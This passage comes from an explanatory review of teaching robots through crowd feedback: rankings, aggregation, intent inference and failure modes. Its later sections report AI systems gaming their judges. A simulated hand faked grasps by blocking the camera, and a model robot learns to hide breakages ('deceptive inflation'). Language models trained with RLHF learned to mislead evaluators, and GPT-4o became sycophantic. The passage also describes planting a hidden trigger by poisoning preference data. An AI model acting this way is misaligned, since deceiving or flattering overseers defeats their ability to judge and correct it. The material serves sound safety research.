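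In 11% of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Often both policies had the same score but the evaluator preferred one of them. For example, two policies both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that put it down on the table beside the bowl, because this seemed more natural. Atreya and colleagues deliberately let evaluators decide what made one policy better, so they may have used different standards.

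The evaluators' freedom to choose tasks makes the results harder to combine. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each policy one score for all tasks, but if a task is so easy that both policies almost always succeed, it says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden categories. Within one category, the chance that evaluators prefer A is:

P(A over B) = σ(a) × [1 − σ(b)]

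Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The value a is A's general ability, plus an adjustment for how well A suits this category, minus the category's difficulty, and b is defined the same way for B. The formula gives the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, A wins 40% of comparisons and B wins 10%. In the other 50%, both succeed or both fail, and a fuller version of the model treats these as possible ties.

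The software starts without information about which tasks are hard, so it infers the categories from the preferences alone. With seven policies and the default 60 categories, it estimates more than 500 numbers from 612 comparisons. Penalties on large values reduce the risk of fitting noise, but the adjustments for individual categories are probably too uncertain to interpret.

To test the ranking from pairwise preferences, evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total, and the researchers ranked the policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking matched this reference ranking much better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The test somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons. The result still supports the argument that a narrow set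 of tasks is a poor basis for ranking general-purpose robots.

The model accounts for differences between comparisons using only the task, not the evaluator. Because evaluators chose the tasks they judged, we can't tell from the data whether two laboratories had different standards or just tried different tasks. Having evaluators from both laboratories judge some of the same recordings would help distinguish these explanations.

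RoboArena gives evaluators one credit for each comparison, which they can spend on testing their own policy. This rewards them for doing evaluations but not for doing them carefully. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions up to 17 July 2026. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often didn't complete their assigned evaluations, and that the leaderboard now marks policies that have little data. Missing evaluations can distort a ranking if people are more likely to finish the ones that suit them. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) says that the maintainers have seen some evidence of manipulation.

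### Averaging, voting or personalising

When people really want different things, better estimates of their reliability don't determine what the robot should do. Suppose ten viewers ask a robot to dance and rate three dances from −1 to 1.

| Dance | Rating from each of six viewers | Rating from each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast spin | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Slow sway | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
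| Some of each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging the ratings selects the mixed dance, which everyone likes a little. A vote for the favourite selects the fast spin by six to four. A personalised robot would spin for the first group and sway for the second.

Averaging uses everyone's feedback, which is useful when each person gives little, and it can produce a compromise that nobody would have put first. But it assumes that a rating of 0.4 means the same to everyone. It also makes sense for ratings but not for movements. If half the crowd wants the robot to pass a table on the left and half on the right, the average path goes into the table.

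Voting works when the robot has to commit to one option, and people only have to rank the options, not rate them. Giving each person one vote also limits the power of heavy users. But the same six viewers can win every time. The weighted draw that Matthews and Bongard used for commands avoids this by giving the minority an occasional turn.

The case for personalising is clearest when the person who gives the command also has to live with the result, as in Suhr and Artzi's game. But personalising requires the software to recognise people and get enough feedback from each one, and most of Cobot's users gave too little. Learning for groups of similar people needs less feedback from each person. In a shared room, though, even a personalised robot has to choose one action for everyone, so Cobot's designers still had to mix their users' policies.

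A rule that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible would also select the mixed dance. This rule protects small groups, but one extreme or dishonest rating can decide what everyone gets.

On a public stream, designers will probably have to start by pooling feedback, because few viewers give enough of it to support a policy of their own. They can still limit each person's influence and keep the individual answers. They need those answers, not just a combined score, to see whether the same people repeatedly object to the same kind of jump and to give that group its own reward model.

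## What commands and verdicts can and cannot reveal about intent

Even unanimous feedback can leave people's intent unclear. A robot that carries a cup across a room without touching anything else will get a "yes" both from people who care only about the cup and from people who also care about the vase beside it. How much a robot can learn about intent depends on which behaviour people see and how carefully they judge it.

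### What the signals can teach

Crowds can teach a robot the shared meaning of simple action words. Viewers' verdicts on "jump" and "move" were regular enough for small networks to predict, and Anetsberger and Bongard count this ability to predict as a basic kind of understanding. By their definition, a robot has grounded a word if it can predict how observers who know the word will respond to its action. Such predictions may be enough to distinguish a jump from a crawl, but they don't explain why anyone wanted the robot to jump.

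Comparisons can show which of two behaviours is closer to a request, even if nobody can define the request. Live feedback also identifies the current agent's mistakes, although a retrained agent may make different ones.

Verdicts apply only to behaviour that somebody watched. If a robot has only fetched books through open doors, its viewers' approval can't show whether it is allowed to break a jammed door. A "yes" may not cover everything in the clip either, since the viewer could have missed a vase falling over in the background.

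A verdict can also mix obedience with liking. With a single pair of buttons, a "no" may mean that the robot disobeyed or that it obeyed in a way the person disliked. The 2017 stream had separate keys for obedience and liking.

Mahoor and colleagues explicitly allow the judge to be someone other than the person who gave the command. A stranger's verdict on "run" is useful because it shows how people generally use the word. But if someone asks for "my cup", a stranger can't tell whether the robot brought the right one. Software could at least record whether each judge had proposed the command.

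### "Bring the cup"

Suppose "bring the cup" has two possible meanings. The narrow one requires only that the cup arrive, while the careful one also requires that the robot not knock anything over. The learner starts by assigning each meaning a probability of 50%. The judges all have the same meaning in mind, but each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time.

| What the clip shows | Chance of "yes" on the narrow reading | Chance of "yes" on the careful reading |
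|---|---|---|
| The cup arrives and nothing falls | 90% | 90% |
| The cup arrives and a vase falls | 90% | 10% |

Bayes' rule updates the odds in favour of the careful reading after each verdict:

new odds = old odds × P(verdict | careful) / P(verdict | narrow)

A "yes" to a tidy clip multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay even after nine such answers, or any number of them.

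Now the robot knocks over a vase on its way, and a judge says "no". This multiplies the odds of the careful reading by 0.9 / 0.1, making it 90% likely. If judges err 30% of the time, the factor is 0.7 / 0.3 and the careful reading is 70% likely. Three independent noes from such judges would raise that to about 93%. The learner can get more information from a single untidy clip than from any number of tidy ones, even if the judge is fairly unreliable.

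The calculation assumes that people say "no" only when they think the agent disobeyed the command. Suppose people with the narrow reading would still say "no" to 40% of clips with a fallen vase because they dislike the mess. If people with the careful reading say "no" to 90% of those clips, the factor is 0.9 / 0.4, and one "no" makes the careful reading only 69% likely.

Real commands have many more possible readings. The fallen vase doesn't show whether the robot should protect everything in the room or only fragile things, or whether it may knock something over in an emergency. Ten independent yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers. If judges never erred, ten clips could answer all ten questions, as long as each clip tested a different one. The hard part is knowing which questions to test, and then showing people a robot that gets them wrong.

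### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

Tens of thousands of comparisons may not solve this problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons. A program judged the comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. The researchers tested each model on comparisons it hadn't seen, then trained a robot to maximise the model's scores.

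| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots found behaviour that scored very highly under the learned rewards, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the worse robot averaged 277 under the learned reward, while the better one averaged 124.

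Most of the feeding examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from in front. The model learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. The signed distance is +10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind it. While the spoon is in front, both measures favour moving it towards the mouth. Beyond the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

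Tien and colleagues got much better results on the reaching task when they removed inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speed. But leaving out relevant inputs can do harm. The critics in Mahoor and colleagues' study received only joint movements and the robot's head position, so a critic like theirs couldn't learn to recognise a fallen vase, no matter how many people objected to it.

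If the test clips resemble the training clips, predicting unseen verdicts is a weak test of whether a model has learned what people want. Even a correct reward can teach an agent the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

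### Is a robot safe if it can predict the verdict?

Mahoor and colleagues define a safe robot as one that can accurately predict how people will judge an action it is considering. This definition is partly a response to the case of the jammed door. Such a robot could predict a "no" for breaking the door to fetch a book and a "yes" for breaking it to fetch life-saving medicine. Nobody would have to write the exception in advance, because people consider what is at stake when they judge.

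The researchers concede that the ability to predict people's reactions is necessary but not sufficient. A robot could correctly predict that people would hate to see it break the door, and break it anyway. Letting the robot act only when it predicts approval could prevent this, but would make prediction errors more dangerous. The feeding robot's reward model judged 97.6% of the unseen comparisons correctly, yet still rated a terrible way of feeding someone above better ones. The predictions must be accurate for the actions the robot is considering, including strange ones that nobody has judged.

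Prediction may not always be necessary, either. A small, slow robot with padded arms could be fairly harmless without predicting anything. The claim that prediction is necessary is more convincing for robots strong enough to break down a door.

The definition also counts a robot as "safer" if its behaviour is easier to judge, so even a robot that viewers always hated could qualify. Mahoor and colleagues call the robots shaped like a table and a starfish safer than several others because the critics for those two robots made smaller errors, but nobody measured whether these robots did less harm.

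The researchers suggest using both approval and prediction to guide the design of physical robots. Engineers would stream simulated versions of a robot, each with a different body, and look for one that the crowd could train to earn consistent approval and whose critic could predict the crowd's verdicts. This might be a cheap way to reject designs that confuse people, although the results would still depend on what viewers could see.

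Whether people approve of a robot's action can differ from whether the action helps. Suppose the robot brings a patient a bottle of medicine with the label facing away from the camera. Everyone watching says "yes", but it is the wrong drug. The robot may have predicted the verdict correctly and still harmed the patient. Or suppose it refuses to bring a patient in pain another dose because that would be dangerous. The patient says "no", although the refusal may have saved their life.

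Better prediction can't solve this, because the prediction was correct in both cases. Showing the judges more, or asking them again once they know the outcome, would help. But the robot would have to predict what people would say if they were well informed, and the crowd's immediate verdicts are only partial evidence of that. If the robot learned to hide its failures from the judges, even this evidence would be misleading.

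### Verdicts as evidence of a hidden goal

An alternative is to reward the robot for what the person actually wants, and treat the person's behaviour as evidence of what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that they act in roughly the best way for their own goal. In the cooperative version, both players receive the same reward:

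R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants, which only the human knows. If the robot works out that someone wants coffee, it should help them get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. If the robot expects a broken door to lower the person's reward, it has a reason to leave the door alone. Mahoor and colleagues' definition doesn't provide that reason.

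The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items while a robot watches. Each is either a paperclip, worth θ, or a staple, worth 1 − θ. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, a robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward will infer a stronger preference than they have and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot will infer that they value both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

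This fits the finding that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. The researchers also compared teaching methods in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. Demonstrations designed to teach worked better than those that only maximised the immediate reward. The demonstrators were programs, so the test shows that such teaching would help but not that people teach this way.

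The theory is harder to apply to a crowd because it assumes one human whose goal stays fixed. Mahoor and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a robot should align with a group of people who want different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to several people with competing objectives, but don't do so in the paper.

They also calculate the best joint strategy by assuming that the human and robot can agree on it beforehand, which they acknowledge is infeasible in reality. They leave the coordination problem for future work. Someone who visits a stream and types "y" has made no such agreement with the robot.

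In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human knows the goal to solve larger versions of the game. Their method also relaxes the assumption that people act rationally, but the robot still needs some model of how a person with a given goal behaves, such as the error rates in the cup example.

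The robot can still misread approval if its model of the judges is wrong. If it assumes that people can read a medicine's label when they can't, it will take their approval as strong evidence that it brought the right drug. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the robot a better objective than approval, but it doesn't determine how much a stranger's "yes" reveals about that objective. A practical system could predict verdicts as Mahoor and colleagues propose, but give less weight to a verdict when the judge couldn't see something important.

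### Can a crowd be wrong about what is interesting?

If a crowd says a robot brought the right medicine, someone can check the bottle. It is less clear how anyone could show that the crowd was wrong about which robot was better at "being interesting", one of Matthews and Bongard's two starting commands.

If the command means "interest the people watching now", their reactions define success. An individual vote is still only evidence of a viewer's reaction, because the viewer might press the wrong key or look at only one of the robots. But if viewers do find a flailing robot more interesting than a walking one, no further fact could prove them wrong.

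If the command means "be interesting for a long time", the crowd can be mistaken. Someone might choose the flailing robot the first time they see it and be bored by the tenth time. Cobot's users got tired of actions they had once rewarded. The votes are then only evidence of lasting interest, and it would make sense to also measure how long people keep watching.

The same votes are weaker evidence of what would interest a wider public, because people who found every robot dull have probably left.

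Designers should therefore decide what the command means before they train the robot. A model that accurately predicts these viewers' reactions has learned the right target if "interesting" means interesting to them now, but if the word means something else, the model may predict every vote correctly and still lead the robot to learn the wrong behavior.

### What feedback in words adds

A "no" after a robot knocks over a vase doesn't reveal whether the problem was the vase, the speed or the choice of cup, whereas "You knocked over the vase" identifies the problem. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could learn from this kind of message when people phrased it however they liked.

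The researchers first recruited 104 pairs of people on Mechanical Turk, each with a teacher and a learner. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the shapes' values, and the teacher sent the learner messages after each round. The researchers sorted this feedback into three types.

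| Type of feedback | Example | Share of rounds containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

Teachers often began by describing what was valuable, then moved on to simple praise as the learner improved. This suggests people give more evaluative feedback once the learner has a rough idea of the goal. Few gave imperative feedback, perhaps because describing the best route was harder than naming a good colour.

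The software turned each message into a sentiment score, ζ, and a list of numbers, f, showing which features the message was about. It then estimated the value of each feature, w, so that:

ζ ≈ f · w

Suppose the robot collects two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher writes "good job". The software assigns two-thirds of the praise to pink squares and one-third to yellow circles, even if the circle lost points. If the teacher writes "yellow circles are bad", the software lowers only its estimate for yellow circles.

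Sumers and colleagues then had 148 other people teach three versions of the software. The score is the average percentage of the highest possible points in a round:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal: uses only what the message states | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic: also makes assumptions about what the teacher left unsaid | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the earlier games | 44.3 |

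The human learners had a small advantage because they could see their scores. The pragmatic learner treated a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise for pink circles. It also lowered its estimates for features a message didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters.

This second assumption is riskier in a home than in a game with a few colours and shapes. If someone says "keep the cup upright", a robot that reasons this way may conclude that the vase is less important, although most people would take for granted that the robot shouldn't knock the vase over.

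In a separate test with messages from the earlier games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with only descriptive feedback and 50.4 with only evaluative feedback. It still learned a lot from praise and criticism alone. But the evaluative messages could also express how pleased the teacher was, so the result doesn't show how well a bare "yes" or "no" would have worked.

Later work combines words with other kinds of teaching. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions such as "Stay away from my laptop" to help choose among the many rewards that could explain a demonstration. It argues that neither demonstrations nor language is reliable enough alone, partly because instructions can also be ambiguous.

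### Asking about what the teaching left open

Robots can also use words to explain what they are unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. They keep the cup upright every time, but their distance from the laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy watching the cup. The researchers describe the chance of a particular movement τ as:

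P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

For each feature i, φ is its measured value, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention they gave it while demonstrating. Because the formula multiplies β by θ, the demonstrations look the same whether the person didn't care about a feature (θ = 0) or didn't pay attention to it (β = 0).

The software looks for features that vary more than they probably would if the person had been controlling them. It then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. If the distance still varies once the person is paying attention to it, they probably don't care much about it. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this kind of explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

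In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements, which a crowd could make online. The software keeps its estimates for the features the person taught well, discards those for the features they neglected, and then looks for pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing questions when the robot could ask only a few.

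The simulated people always focused on the features the explanation named, so the simulation couldn't test whether explanations would direct real people's attention. A study with real participants found that the explanations and the new method of choosing questions each helped, and worked better together. But asking people to focus on one feature may make it harder to learn how they would trade it against others, such as how much closer to the laptop they would let the robot go to avoid spilling the coffee.

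Both methods also need a list of features that might matter. The robot could show people two ways to bring the cup, one of which knocks over a vase, and ask which they prefer, but only if the vase is on the list. A viewer who types "mind the vase" could supply the missing feature, if the software does more than count the message as a "no".

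## How learning from non-expert feedback fails

Some viewers of a robot's stream may give poor feedback because they are distracted or want the robot to fail. Even careful, friendly viewers may approve of a robot that only appears to have done its job. The learning algorithm causes other failures, such as looping for reward and catastrophic forgetting. But when the feedback favours the wrong behaviour, a better algorithm may only learn that behaviour faster.

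### Judges who make mistakes

Inattention mostly adds random answers. Suppose a viewer judges jumps correctly 90% of the time when watching, but guesses on the 30% of runs they don't watch. Their overall accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. A majority vote of three attentive viewers would be right about 97% of the time, and it would take nine distracted viewers to match that. Most runs on the Vermont streams had far fewer than nine votes.

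Random errors in feedback slow learning, but on average the feedback still favours the better behaviour. Torne and colleagues' robots used feedback only to decide where to practise, and they still reached their goals when the researchers added a lot of noise to that feedback. Errors that depend on how a behaviour looks are more dangerous, because additional voters repeat them instead of cancelling them out.

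Few studies have directly measured how often online crowds misjudge robots. The most useful measurement comes from Balsells and colleagues, who screened their Mechanical Turk workers by making four of each worker's twelve questions control questions. Workers passed if they gave at most one wrong answer and at most one "I don't know". Of the 78 workers, 12 (15%) failed.

Four questions can't show what kind of mistakes people were making. If every worker had been right 82% of the time, about 15% of them would have failed through bad luck. The failure rate could be the same if about 17 people clicked at random and everyone else answered perfectly. A random clicker has a 31% chance of passing, so about five of the 17 would have stayed in the data.

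These workers were also better than a typical crowd. They all had a qualification that Amazon gives to workers with a good record, and they earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. The screening used up a third of their answers. The benefit of the control questions is unknown because Balsells and colleagues didn't also train a robot on unscreened answers.

Other robot studies give only partial figures. In Suhr and Artzi's game, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, but some of those errors came from the software's timing rules. Wang and colleagues' figures for failures that people didn't correct are uncertain because their labels may be swapped.

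### Judges who get tired or too generous

Torne and colleagues designed their website so that tired people could leave instead of guessing. They asked each volunteer for only 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes, and let them stop at any time or click "I don't know". If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the software moved on. The 109 volunteers gave an average of about 25 answers, so some must have stopped early or skipped questions.

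Keeping sessions short is sensible, but the researchers didn't compare short sessions with longer ones or report the volunteers' error rate. Fatigue would be easy to measure by repeating some early questions near the end of a session. If people contradict themselves more often on late questions than on early ones, the sessions are too long.

People also differ in how freely they praise. A generous crowd might say "yes" to 95% of good jumps and 60% of bad ones. A bad jumper with 100 votes would then have 60 yeses and 40 noes, for a net score of 20, while a good jumper with ten votes would have a net score of about 9. Software that used net scores would rank the bad jumper higher because more people had seen it. The 2017 Twitch stream partly avoided this with a rule that a robot could not win if it had been shown more often than its rival.

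Asking people to compare two robots removes this kind of generosity, since someone who likes everything must still choose one. Another option is to subtract each person's average rating from their votes, but this can punish good behaviour. If someone happens to watch only good robots, half of them will still get below-average scores.

### People who want the robot to misbehave

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Users produced some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat what they typed. The case is therefore weaker evidence about learning from feedback than its reputation suggests, but it shows how quickly strangers can find and exploit a weakness in a public system.

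A crowd that trains a robot can attack it through commands or votes. Twitch Plays Robotics banned users the first time they abused the site or other people. Moderators can recognise insults and filters can block swear words, but a filter would miss "drop it on the cat" because it contains only ordinary words, and a dishonest "yes" looks the same as an honest one. Designers of physical robots need limits on speed and force that votes can't change.

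One determined attacker could have had a large effect on the Vermont streams. Viewers of the third stream judged 28,409 runs over more than nine months. Each run lasted thirty seconds, so someone voting for eight hours a day could judge that many in a month. A cap on votes per person would help, but the attacker could open more accounts.

Software that weights people by reliability can even make coordinated attacks more powerful. Chhan and colleagues' method gives more weight to people whose answers vary together, on the assumption that they agree because they are right. Suppose ten honest viewers are each right 70% of the time, and three attackers secretly agree on a random answer to every question. The covariance is 0.16 between any two honest viewers and 1 between any two attackers. The attackers' agreement is the main pattern in the covariances, so the method gives them all the weight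 and the honest viewers none.

An attacker can also build a good reputation and lie only when it matters. Someone who answers every question correctly except those about "stop", which make up 5% of the total, is right 95% of the time. With the log-odds weights for combining judges, this person's vote has a weight of 2.94. Seven honest judges who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.84, so the attacker can outvote all seven together on "stop".

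This kind of selective lying can also poison a dataset used to train a reward model. An attacker might answer honestly unless the clips show a red cup, and then always prefer the one in which the robot drops it. If 50 of 10,000 comparisons include a red cup, the lies make up 0.5% of the data. A model that learned the lies could still predict 99.5% of the honest verdicts, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in language models by changing a small share of the preference data. A physical robot might be harder to corrupt, because it also has to learn the movement.

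Designers can measure reliability separately for each command, look for accounts that agree with each other suspiciously often, and hide control questions that resemble the real ones. Balsells and colleagues used control questions to find workers who had misunderstood the task, but that doesn't test whether such questions would stop a saboteur. A saboteur who recognises a control question can answer it correctly.

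### Looking successful on camera

A robot can learn behavior that misleads even honest judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people choose the better of two video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The training method makes this kind of mistake easy to overlook. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In one task, a simulated robot practiced for about 70 hours and learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A reward model supplied the rest of the feedback. If the model has learned that a hand covering an object is good, it can reward that position thousands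 of times before anyone sees another clip.

A robot can learn to fake success even when people value real success more. Suppose judges approve of 95% of real grasps, 10% of obvious misses and 80% of clips in which the hand only covers the object. Early in training, a robot that tries to grasp the object succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise obviously misses, so it earns approval on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10%, or 27%, of its attempts. If it instead tries to cover the object, which is much easier, and succeeds 90% of the time, it earns approval on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. Training will therefore favour covering the object, and the robot may never practise grasping enough to get good at it.

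OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth, but gave no figures for the improvement. A second camera at the side could also help. If judges who saw both views approved only 10% of the fake grasps, covering the object would earn approval less often than grasping it.

Extra camera views slow down each judgement, though, and a viewer may look at only one of them. A camera also can't show whether a grip is firm or a lid is tight. For grasping, a better test is to make the robot lift the object and shake it before anyone votes. Moving the camera between runs would also make it harder for the robot to exploit one blind spot, including when software judges the robot from a single camera image.

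### When judges see only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why training on approval can produce this behaviour. They assume that the agent knows everything about the situation, while the judge sees only part of it and has to guess the rest. If s is what really happened and o is what the judge saw, the judge's estimate of its value is:

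G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

G(s′) is the true value of a possible course of events s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the judge assigns to s′ given o. The sum is over every possible s′. Standard training from human comparisons maximises G_obs instead of G.

Suppose a robot is asked to bring a cup to a table, and judges see only a picture of the room at the end. When it tries, the robot succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise breaks the cup. Delivering the cup is worth 10, breaking it is worth −10, and not trying is worth 0. The robot can also sweep the pieces under a cupboard, which is worth −12 because someone may cut themselves. When judges see a clean floor and no cup, they think there is a 20% chance that the robot has hidden a broken one.

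| Robot's plan | True average value | Value according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and leave any pieces in view | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Try, and hide any pieces | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Don't try | 0 | −2.4 |

The robot will learn to hide the pieces, although nobody wanted this and the judges dislike hidden pieces more than visible ones. Hiding them would stop being the best plan only if judges who saw a clean floor thought there was at least an 83% chance of a hidden breakage. Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes judges overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and also gets a higher score from them.

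Judges who are too suspicious cause a different problem. Suppose the robot puts plates in a closed cupboard, which is worth 10, but judges who see the closed door think there is only a 50% chance that the plates are inside, so they value the result at 5. If the robot holds every plate up to the camera first, the job takes so long that it is worth only 7, but the judges can see that it is done and value it at 7. The robot will learn the slower method. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value to stop judges from underestimating the work.

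They prove that if the policy judges rate highest differs from the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge and that judges don't know the robot's policy. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons. An ideal judge who knew exactly how the robot behaved could allow for hidden breakages, but someone watching a stream can't know this.

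One possible remedy is to account for the judge's beliefs in training, so that the software treats approval of a clean floor as approval of what the judge thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four very small simulations of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages or produce too many. The standard method failed in all four, while the new method found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

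In the tests, the software received the judge's exact beliefs as input, which nobody would know for a crowd of strangers. Even exact beliefs may not be enough to work out what the judge values. If a judge always thinks two hidden outcomes are equally likely, assigning them values of 10 and −10 gives an average of 0, and so does assigning both a value of 0. The judge would make the same choices in both cases, so more feedback could never reveal whether the difference between the outcomes matters to the judge.

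### More convincing without being more correct

Lang and colleagues' theory shows what can happen with simplified judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their language models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and the researchers could check both kinds of answer against a known solution.

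For the questions, the models learned from two reward models, one that predicted people's judgements of similar answers and one that predicted general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

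Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
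|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models got hardly any better at the tasks. They became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or arguing more consistently. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators used all their time on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't making less effort.

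In the worst case, people judging between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Adding judges and taking a majority vote would increase the error rate. If eleven people were each right 41.5% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right only about 28% of the time. Methods for combining a crowd's votes usually assume that most people are right more often than not, and training on approval can undermine that assumption.

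Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were really correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. A detector designed to find misleading outputs did little better than chance on the models trained on the flawed reward, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

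The models were small and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time, so the exact numbers may not apply to other systems. The programming result is also less direct evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from tests. But a viewer of a robot stream is in an even weaker position to judge than those evaluators were, usually with thirty seconds and no way to look behind the furniture.

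### When approval displaces the aim

People can reward the wrong behaviour even when they see all of it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a second post, OpenAI named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one factor. The update had added this data as an extra reward signal, alongside changes involving memory and newer information. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model flatter users more. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

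Changing only the weight given to user feedback can change which answer earns the higher total reward. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The result changes when the main reward's share falls below about 57%.

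OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences to test updates on a small number of people before a full release. If users like flattery, a model that training has made flattering will tend to pass such a test. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to a model before launch, which it informally called "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but Futurism reports that the company ignored warnings from expert testers.

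This is good evidence that such a failure can reach a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison without those ratings. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't report how well this worked.

### What carries over from chatbots to robots

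Robots can have the same problem when designers combine approval with another reward. Users of a cleaning robot might give a thumbs up when it finishes quickly and quietly. If their approval counts for too much, the robot may learn to clean the middle of the room and leave the dirt under the sofa. On a public stream, viewers may prefer a robot that falls over in a funny way to one that walks well. Separate keys for obedience and liking, as on the 2017 stream, partly address this problem.

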